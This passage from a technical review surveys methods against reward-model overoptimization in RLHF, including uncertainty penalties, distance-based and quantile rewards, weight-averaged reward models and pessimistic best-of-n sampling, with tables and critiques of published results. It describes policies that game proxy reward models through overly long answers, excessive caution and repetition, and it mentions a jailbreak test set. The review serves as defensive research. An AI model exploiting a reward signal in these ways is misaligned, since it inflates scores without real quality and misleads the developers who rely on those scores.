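The first tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and proxy reward model, and 13-billion-parameter gold models. The datasets were TL;DR and Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers flipped 30 percent of the gold model's labels and ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty.

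During ordinary PPO, last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both datasets. Disagreement in an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on TL;DR, and using five models did not fix this. Another single-model method, a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 training examples, also tracked the gap, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed.

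As with the LoRA ensembles, this pattern alone can't show that the estimate separates good responses from bad ones at the same stage of training. The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven, because the ensemble's smaller members were apparently used to predict the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model that was not among them.

Gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO, while AdvPO kept it high with a small KL divergence. Some of this benefit may come from limiting drift, which a KL penalty could also do.

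The next tests did include a KL penalty (coefficient 0.05), and the reward models were trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts were inconsistent or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentages of prompts on which the method named first won and lost, out of 200 prompts for Anthropic HH and 100 for TL;DR.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH, won / lost | TL;DR, won / lost |
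|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs. PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Penalty on each response vs. ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs. penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

A last-layer penalty on each response clearly outperforms PPO on TL;DR, but the difference on Anthropic HH could easily be due to chance. AdvPO outperforms PPO on both datasets.

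The references seem to account for much of that gain on TL;DR. AdvPO beats PPO by almost the same margin as it beats AdvPO without references, which suggests that AdvPO without references was not much better than PPO. The fairest test of the penalty is therefore to compare AdvPO with PPO using the same references. AdvPO leads in that comparison on both datasets. Neither lead is conclusive alone, but the two together are unlikely to be due to chance.

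Zhang and colleagues also used different rules to select the final PPO and AdvPO models. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which may favor overoptimized policies. For AdvPO, they added the requirement that uncertainty not be rising continuously. Part of AdvPO's advantage may come from this better selection rule.

A penalty based on five LoRA reward models did worst against AdvPO, losing 65.5 to 19.0 percent on Anthropic HH and 84 to 16 percent on TL;DR. Zhai and colleagues got good results with the same kind of ensemble, so this baseline may have been poorly tuned.

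### Distance from the starting policy's features

The starting policy's responses can also define what counts as familiar. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model, InfoRM, with an information bottleneck. An encoder compresses each response into a small list of noisy features, s, and the score depends only on those features. An extra term in the loss penalizes the information that s carries about the response, so training tends to discard details that do not help predict preferences.

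During PPO, the researchers subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

√((s − m)ᵀC⁻¹(s − m)),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of s over the starting policy's responses. This measures each difference in units of normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a change of 1 adds a distance of 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

The Mahalanobis penalty is closer in purpose to a KL penalty than to an estimate of reward uncertainty. Both penalties discourage departures from the starting policy, but the KL penalty lowers the reward for a response that the policy has made more probable, whatever its features. The Mahalanobis penalty lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the features that InfoRM uses for scoring stay within their normal range.

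Miao and colleagues had no gold reward model, so they relied on GPT-4's judgments. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won and lost by a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of prompts about unsafe requests.

| Opponent | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
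| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 50.3 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 10.8 | 41.2 / 19.2 | 57.9 / 10.7 |

The distance penalty helps most on the two safety datasets, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still showed some overoptimization. On the other two datasets, it performs about as well as using no penalty and much better than the KL penalty, which seems to have limited the policy's improvement.

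The large wins over the ensemble come mainly from the new reward model, InfoRM. Without any penalty, it beat the variance rule by 48.7 to 15.6 percent on Anthropic Helpful and 53.6 to 13.1 percent on Anthropic Harmless. The distance penalty mattered more in some cases, such as Anthropic Harmless with Qwen2.5-7B, where unpenalized InfoRM lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, 29.7 to 37.8 percent. Adding the distance penalty reversed that result.

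The researchers also asked GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model, using signs such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses were far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's features. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were not reliably cases of exploitation, so a developer can't assume the same distance penalty will work with an existing reward model.

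Distance can also serve as a warning during training. If the starting policy's features are roughly normal, only about 1 percent of its responses should fall beyond the 99th percentile of the expected distances. Miao and colleagues found that the share of responses beyond this threshold stayed low early in PPO, then rose sharply as the policy began to exploit the reward model. A developer could monitor this share without a gold model to help decide when to stop training.

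### A predictor trained to recognize typical responses

Another way to measure novelty comes from research on exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting states that a neural network predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned this bonus into a penalty for use in best-of-n sampling.

1. The policy writes responses to a set of training prompts. No preference labels are necessary.
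2. A frozen reward model processes each response, and the researchers record its internal features T(x, y) at one layer.
3. A smaller network, P, learns to predict those features from the prompt and response by minimizing ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. For a new response, the squared prediction error measures novelty. The error should be small for typical responses and larger for unusual ones.

The selection rule is a lower confidence bound, meaning a deliberately low estimate of the reward:

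r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The researchers standardized the rewards and the prediction errors before combining them. In their experiments, λ was a mixing weight, with λ = 0 using only the reward model and λ = 1 using only novelty.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and most tests used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. True quality here means answering correctly, so the results don't depend on a gold model. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy at n = 512, or 5.2 nats.

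| Dataset | Reward model, peak / n = 512 | Novelty only, peak / n = 512 | Both, peak / n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and prevented most of the later decline. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' table, although they say it improved steadily with n. The 15.5 percent relative gain they highlight appears to compare the penalized method's peak with the reward model's final accuracy. When both are measured at n = 512, the relative gain is 13 percent.

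Choosing the most typical response, without using a reward score, beat the reward model on all three datasets. It also beat the combination on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The reward model was therefore a weak baseline, and a better one might gain less from the penalty.

Much of the penalty's benefit may come from favoring correctly formatted answers. The prompt required the policy to end its answer with a particular marker and a number. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the marker first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The reward model's 1.7 percent accuracy on BigBench-Hard also suggests formatting failures, because many of those tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which random guesses in the right format would score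 much higher.

The method was not very sensitive to λ. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 76.0 percent at λ = 0.4, 80.2 percent at 0.6 and 81.0 percent at 0.8. The choice of target features mattered more. When the predictor learned the output of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, and peak accuracy was never higher than with the reward model alone.

The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones on the features they were meant to reproduce, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 percent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error stops indicating novelty.

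### Could these estimates catch an error that every ensemble member makes?

Single-model variance estimates could flag some responses that all members of an ensemble overrate, as the padded response in the two-parameter example shows, but there is no direct evidence that they do so in practice. None of the four papers tests whether these estimates give such responses higher uncertainty than good responses with equally high scores. The closest evidence is that combining Laplace estimates with an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and that last-layer uncertainty kept rising on TL;DR when ensemble disagreement did not.

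A method that measures distance from the starting policy, like Miao and colleagues' or Yu and colleagues', could flag the summaries that had doubled in length, one of the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. But it would also penalize summaries that were unusual because they were better.

The Laplace and last-layer estimates might miss scoring errors on very long summaries. Both treat the score as linear near the trained weights, so they measure uncertainty about how much weight each feature deserves. If the training comparisons varied widely in length, the weight on length would be well determined, and the uncertainty would stay fairly low even for very long summaries. The error comes from extrapolating the benefit of length beyond the range of the data, and neither estimate accounts for the possibility that longer summaries stop being better there.

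Lists would be harder to catch with any of these methods, because the helpfulness data already contained roughly 3,500 of them. If we consider only a feature that is 1 for lists and 0 otherwise, 3,500 examples reduce last-layer uncertainty to about 0.017b, compared with about 0.7b for a feature that appeared in only one training response, if κ = 1. Being a list would therefore add little to a penalty on an individual response. AdvPO bases its penalty on the policy's average, but that penalty can never be larger than the average penalty on individual responses, so it would not stop the policy from writing more lists either.

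## Penalizing with a lower quantile

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for a response instead of a single number. A developer can then use a low point in that range as the reward, such as the score that the response has a 5 percent chance of falling below. In most published work, the range describes disagreement among raters rather than error in the reward model. Experiments with these models have mostly measured benchmark accuracy, average reward or the ranking of harmful answers. The one experiment that tracked independently judged quality during PPO training did not use a lower quantile as the penalty in its main result.

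### Learning a quantile

The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value that a random draw falls below with probability τ. A reward model can learn it directly from numerical ratings by minimizing the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a rating s and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

τ(s − q) if s ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − s) if s < q.

Suppose five raters give a response 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the developer wants the 25 percent quantile. Each point a rating is above q adds 0.25 to the loss, and each point below q adds 0.75.

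| Prediction q | Loss from higher ratings | Loss from lower ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 3.6 (the mean) | 0.80 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The best prediction is 3. In general, raising q by a small amount d adds (1 − τ)d to the loss for every rating below q and removes τd for every rating above it. These effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below q.

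The pinball loss needs ratings, but most preference datasets contain only comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fitted distributions to comparisons instead. One version of their model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If response A won the comparison, the loss is

−log Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

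where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, so it can represent skewed distributions or distributions with several peaks.

### When a quantile differs from subtracting the standard deviation

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the τ-quantile is μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ). This equals μ − 1.28σ at 10 percent, μ − 1.645σ at 5 percent and μ − 2.33σ at 1 percent. Using a fixed lower quantile is therefore the same as subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

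The two penalties can differ when the score distributions are skewed. Suppose most raters like response A mildly but a few hate it, so its score is 2.5 with probability 0.9 and −2.5 with probability 0.1. Response B seems ordinary to most raters but a few love it, so its score is 1.5 with probability 0.9 and 6.5 with probability 0.1. Both responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so subtracting 1.645 standard deviations gives each a reward of −0.47. The 5 percent quantile is −2.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

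A lower quantile ranks responses differently from a standard-deviation penalty only when the shape of the distribution varies between responses. If every response had the same shape, even a skewed one, and differed only in location and width, a fixed quantile would equal the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

A quantile also doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. If only 4 percent of raters hated response A, its 5 percent quantile would be 2.5, no matter how low their scores were. Hahami and colleagues suggest using conditional value at risk, the average of the scores in the lower tail, when extreme scores are fairly common.

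### Rater disagreement and lack of data

A reward distribution can be wide because raters disagree about a response (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the reward model has too little data to score it accurately (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose half of all people like a response. If like counts as 1 and dislike as 0, the standard deviation of individual verdicts is 0.5 no matter how many people one asks. The standard error of the estimated share falls from 0.35 with 2 raters to 0.05 with 100 and 0.005 with 10,000.

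A reward model that predicts an even split for this response is correct, so optimization has no error to exploit. But if the estimate came from only two raters, there is a one in four chance that both liked the response and the model overrates it. Best-of-n sampling and PPO favor such overestimates. So only epistemic uncertainty indicates that the predicted average may be wrong.

Low rater disagreement doesn't rule out extrapolation errors such as length bias, because a model trained on consistent labels can predict a high score with little spread for an answer that is far too long. The predicted quantile is also a neural network's estimate, so optimization can exploit its errors just as it exploits errors in a predicted mean.

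An experiment in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* shows that rater disagreement may reveal little about error. The researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels. The model's uncertainty rose as that share approached half, then fell once most labels were reversed and the model learned to prefer the worse responses. A measure of label consistency should behave this way, but a penalty based on it would not have caught the mistake.

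Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their distributions do not describe uncertainty from limited data and need not narrow even with infinite data. They used Anthropic HH, in which half the comparisons judge helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied. The predicted spread accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half, 23 percent when it trained on the harmlessness half, and 47 percent when it trained on both, even though it then had more data.

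Some designs estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimated rater disagreement from the variance each model predicted and epistemic uncertainty from the largest gap between three such models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates both with one model, using a random internal representation for ambiguity in the preferences and random final-layer weights for epistemic uncertainty.

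Keeping the two estimates separate matters for the penalty. Suppose three models all predict a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 for one response. For a second response, they predict means of 0.8, 2 and 3.2, each with a variance of 0.04. Adding the average variance to the variance of the means gives a total of 1 for both responses, so a penalty on the total treats them alike, even though the models show a lack of knowledge about the average score only for the second.

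### Avoiding very bad responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a fixed lower quantile as the score. They collected jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each prompt. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with human choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. All the models were trained on the combined data.

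| Reward model and score | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the quantile helped with both models, but it improved less on an ordinary reward model than on the mean of the same distribution. For the normal distribution, the 1 percent quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The drop was larger with the more flexible distribution, possibly because it can represent skew, but the two models also differ in other ways.

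In this case, penalizing rater disagreement is useful in itself. A harmful answer can score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, and a low quantile gives more weight to the bad score. But Siththaranjan and colleagues only ranked existing responses and did not optimize a policy, so their result is not direct evidence about overoptimization.

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained policies as well as a reward model. He built the reward model on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base and trained it with the pinball loss to predict 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 percent, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. A small network then weighted the attributes, and the model averaged their quantiles using those weights.

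This averaging can hide conflicts between attributes. Suppose everyone gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. With equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the distribution has no spread. Dorka calls this a mixture distribution, but a true mixture would put half the probability on 0 and half on 1, so its lower quantiles would be 0, reflecting the harmlessness score.

The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicted single values for the attributes. This evaluation used the mean of the distribution, so it does not test the quantiles as a penalty.

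Dorka used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the mean reward and another on the average of −e^(−λr) over the predicted quantiles. This average gives low scores more weight and ranks responses in the same order as the pessimistic exponential reward with β = 1/λ. Both rewards used the whole distribution, although Hahami and colleagues describe this work as optimizing lower quantiles.

The risk-averse policy ended training with higher predicted quantiles from 5 to 25 percent and about the same predicted mean. Dorka concluded that it would produce fewer extremely poor responses. However, the same reward model supplied both the training reward and these measurements. The measurements show that training achieved its objective, but the experiment had no independent judge to count bad responses and no gold reward curve.

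### A penalty for moving toward uncertain responses

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) claimed in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that accounting for variance makes alignment less risky. They trained ten scoring heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data for each. The heads' disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, limited because they share a base model.

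Their method changes the KL penalty instead of taking a quantile. In the experiments, the reward was

r(x, y) − βσ(x, y) log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the ten scores. The policy pays more for making a response more likely if the heads disagree about it. A response that is uncertain but no more likely than before incurs no charge, whereas an ordinary uncertainty penalty would lower its reward immediately.

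They proved that, under certain assumptions, a variance-based limit on the policy carries no greater risk than the usual limit of leaving it worse than the starting policy. The proof assumes that the errors in the scores are independent between responses and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and known variances, so it doesn't cover the systematic errors that cause gold reward to fall.

The paper's formula for the optimal policy is also missing a term. It makes a response's probability proportional to π_init e^(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward. Solving the stated problem gives (R − ν)/(βσ²) in the exponent, where ν is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without ν, adding the same number to every score could change which response the policy prefers.

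The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the policy. It continued the openings of movie reviews by at most ten tokens (words or word fragments). Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with each method, tuned β so that both sets had the same final KL divergence, and scored the policies with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Policy | Average judge reward | Variance across policies |
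|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.060 |
| Variance-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The variance-weighted policies were more consistent but gained only 0.03 over the starting policy, a fifth of ordinary PPO's gain. Whether they were less risky depends on the definition of risk. If rewards are roughly normal across policies, about 39 percent of the variance-weighted policies would fall below the starting average, compared with 27 percent of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what the theorem would suggest. But the variance-weighted policies would have fewer very bad outcomes, with about 2 percent falling below zero, compared with 8 percent for ordinary PPO.

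These are average rewards at the end of training, with no curve showing how they changed as optimization increased. Ordinary PPO also finished well above the starting policy, so there was no clear overoptimization for the penalty to prevent.

### Win rates during and after PPO

Lou and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on ratings of several attributes. Their first training method drew a score from the predicted normal distribution and minimized the squared difference between that score and the human rating. On average, that loss equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so training pushes the variance toward zero no matter how much raters disagree. Predicted standard deviations fell to around 0.01.

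Maximizing the likelihood of the ratings avoids this problem, and Lou and colleagues used that method for the uncertainty experiments. But the squared-error model scored higher on RewardBench, 92.9 to the likelihood model's 91.7, so a developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would have picked the model with less useful uncertainty estimates.

To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers compared ordinary conversations with multiplication problems with random numbers. The gap between the three models was much larger on the multiplication problems. This test was easy because the ordinary examples came from the models' own training data and had consistent ratings. Detecting a subtly overrated answer to a familiar kind of prompt is harder.

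During PPO training, Lou and colleagues penalized responses whose reward uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This test appears to have used a single model's predicted variance, so it mainly penalized rater disagreement. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat the starting policy in 60.2 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The penalty raised this win rate at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, most of all at 50. It therefore improved the final policy, but the researchers did not report how proxy and gold reward changed during training, so the gain may not have come from delaying a decline in gold reward.

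*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* comes closest to testing such a delay. Its reward model predicts a normal distribution for each response and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores. The penalty is λ times a response's average overlap with the distributions of other responses seen in training. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√[2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] · exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))].

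The overlap is an odd measure of uncertainty because it also depends on the means. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when one is 4 points higher. With λ = 10, as in the main experiment, the penalty from that one comparison falls from 10 to 1.4. A response that the model badly overrates could therefore get a smaller penalty than an ordinary one. More spread can also reduce the overlap. With equal means, raising one standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.44.

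The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with answers from GPT-4o throughout training. Before training, the policy won 14.6 percent of comparisons.

| Reward | Step with highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five-model ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five-model ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
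| Five-model ensemble, variance rule | 896 | 47.8% |
| Distributional model, overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The overlap penalty produced a later and higher peak than the ordinary reward model. The ensembles also peaked later, but only the one that used the minimum peaked higher, and by just 1.2 points. All the peaks fall on multiples of 64 steps, so if the researchers evaluated the policy every 64 steps, the overlap penalty peaked only one evaluation after the ensembles. They measured progress in steps instead of KL divergence, so some of the delay could be because the policy changed more slowly.

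Another test used μ − λσ, a fixed quantile of the predicted normal distribution, as the reward. This reward performed worse than the overlap penalty. The paper gives no separate λ for this test. If it used the main setting of 10, the reward was ten standard deviations below the mean, far lower than any quantile a developer would normally choose. The result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate quantile such as 5 percent.

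The lower bounds in *RewardUQ* represent epistemic uncertainty, and for its ensembles of heads they correspond to about the 2.3 percent quantile of a normal distribution. However, that 2026 comparison did not optimize a policy. There seems to be no published experiment that optimizes a fixed lower quantile, uses the mean of the same distribution as a control, and tracks gold reward against KL divergence. A first experiment could use best-of-n sampling, which would take little compute.

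## Comparing the penalty with other ways to limit overoptimization

A developer considering an uncertainty penalty could instead use a stronger KL penalty, a more robust reward model, a more cautious way of selecting responses, or new preference labels. Each of these has reduced overoptimization relative to a single reward model in at least some experiments. In the one study that compared new labels with ensembles, the labels helped more. The main studies of merged reward models and cautious selection did not compare these methods with a penalty for disagreement, so they can't show whether the methods work better than the penalty.

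### What a fair comparison requires

Both methods should use the same amount of compute, so the baseline for an ensemble of five full reward models should be a single reward model about five times as large, not one member of the ensemble. The comparison also needs the plain mean of the same five models as a control, to show what the penalty adds to averaging. Both methods should get equal tuning too, since a method that gets ten trial runs has an advantage over a baseline that gets one.

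Each method also needs its own KL coefficient. Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent a decline with a single reward model, but only 0.01 with a penalized ensemble. Running both at 0.01 would therefore exaggerate the ensemble's benefit, and running both at 0.2 would hide much of it. Researchers should then compare the methods' gold reward at equal KL divergence.

Several seeds are necessary because small differences can easily be due to chance. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of

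s√(2/k),

where k is the number of seeds per method. With s = 3 percentage points, the standard error is 2.4 points for three seeds and 1.5 for eight. Reducing it to 1 point takes 18 seeds. Ideally, each seed covers the whole process, including training the reward models.

Finally, the judge should not be trained on the proxy's preference data, because a judge trained on the same data can miss reward hacking, as happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

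### Merging several reward models into one

An ensemble can also combine its members' weights instead of their scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on "weight averaged reward models", took this approach.

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, with a scoring layer already fitted to that model's features.
2. Fine-tune M copies on the same preferences, but vary the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. The copies can also start from different checkpoints of the supervised training that came before.
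3. Average each weight across the M copies.

The result is one reward model that uses no more compute to score a response than any single member does. Training still takes M runs, but a developer who searches for good settings may already have done those runs.

Averaging the copies' weights works here because a shared pretrained base keeps those weights compatible, so the merged model is at least as accurate as the copies are on average. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch, so the method can't use separately pretrained bases, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles.

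Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why merging weights might suppress memorized label noise. In this model, each run either learns a given feature or ignores it, and its final layer uses only the features it learned.

- Averaging scores gives the feature a strength of m/M, because each run that learned it contributes fully.
- Averaging weights gives it a strength of m/M in the feature extractor and m/M again in the final layer, so its overall strength is (m/M)².

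With five runs, a feature that all of them learned keeps its full strength whether their scores or their weights are averaged. A quirk that one run memorized from a wrong label has a strength of 0.2 after score averaging but only 0.04 after weight averaging, and the suppression should be stronger in deeper networks. However, an error that every run learns also keeps its full strength under weight averaging, and a disagreement penalty doesn't catch it either. Weight averaging also leaves only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

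To test this explanation, the researchers swapped 25 percent of the training labels and combined two reward models in two ways, by merging them into one model and by averaging their scores. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the averaged scores did. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from new policies, where all the plotted results were within about one percentage point of each other.

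Merging made a larger difference under optimization. Ramé and colleagues trained reward models on the TL;DR summarization task with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. They measured quality with a separate control reward model that was larger than the proxies and pretrained differently. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,000, merging two models worked better than averaging their scores, and merging six worked better still.

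In reinforcement learning, policies trained on the mean score of two reward models soon began to exploit it. Merging two models into one instead gave significantly higher control reward. Merging ten models delayed the decline in control reward longer than merging six but did not raise its peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

PaLM-L chose summaries from a policy trained with WARM over those from a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. PaLM-L also produced the training labels, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the WARM summaries too. A single reward model is also a weaker baseline than an ensemble.

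The comparison with score averaging is more relevant here, but it has two limitations. Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, to limit computation, and did not test the minimum or the variance rule. They also varied the KL coefficient for WARM and for a single reward model, but not for the score average. WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than the single model did, so the score average might also have done better with a different coefficient.

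### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Another approach limits how strongly selection can favor any one response, without estimating which scores are wrong. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for choosing among sampled responses and proved that ordinary best-of-n fails under certain conditions.

Their analysis starts with the reward model's average squared error on responses from the starting policy:

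ε² = E[(proxy reward − true reward)²].

This average can be small even if the reward model badly overrates a few rare responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the responses it selects is at most nε². The average size of their error is then at most ε√n, a bound that grows with n.

A larger n also makes it more likely that the pool contains a good response. How large n must be depends on coverage, which describes how well the starting policy already covers the responses of a better policy, π*. The coverage coefficient is

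C = average of π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x) over responses from π*.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. Suppose 2 percent of the starting policy's answers are correct, and π* gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions relative to one another. Each correct answer is then 50 times as likely under π* as under the starting policy, so C = 50.

Up to constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues' bound on how far best-of-n falls short of π* is

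R·C/n + √(nε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as n increases and the second rises. They also constructed cases in which the shortfall really does grow in proportion to √(nε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the decline is not just a result of a loose bound.

An invented example shows both effects.

| Type of response | Share of samples | Proxy reward | True reward |
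|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9 percent of samples. The average true reward from best-of-n is 0.53 at n = 10 and 0.68 at n = 100, but only 0.33 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, best-of-n almost always finds a flawed response, and the average true reward is nearly zero.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the probability of each response to

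π(y | x) = π_init(y | x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β}.

The developer chooses β, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (These symbols are unrelated to the λ and β in the ensemble penalties.) In practice, the algorithm draws n responses and estimates λ from their scores. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with probability proportional to (r − λ)/β, and returns the first it accepts.

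This policy maximizes proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy, which equals (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the coverage coefficient of the new policy itself. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows why this is a useful quantity to penalize:

average error under π = E_init[(π/π_init) · error] ≤ √E_init[(π/π_init)²] · √E_init[error²] = √(C_π · ε²).

Keeping C_π small therefore limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors, wherever those errors occur. In the invented example, the method gives the following results once n is large.

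| β | Chance of a good response | Chance of a flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 40.6% | 5.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.005 | 80.1% | 10.0% | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.74 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

With β = 0.005, the average true reward is higher than best-of-n achieves at any n, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. But the method does not distinguish good responses from flawed ones, so if β is too small, it selects the flawed ones every time. An uncertainty penalty could do better if each flawed response's scores varied across the reward models.

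Huang and colleagues proved that, with the best β, the method's shortfall from π* is at most proportional to √(Cε²). No method with the same access to the policy and the reward model can improve on that in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If the reward model's error ε falls to a tenth, the method's bound also falls to a tenth, but the best-of-n bound falls only to about a fifth, even with the best n. But choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't.

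The experiments used tasks with known answers. The next table shows how much each method changed accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, as a percentage of the starting model's accuracy. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and the standard errors were 0.8 to 2.0 points.

| Starting model | Weak reward model (1.4B), pessimistic | Weak reward model, best-of-n | Strong reward model (8B), pessimistic | Strong reward model, best-of-n |
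|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |

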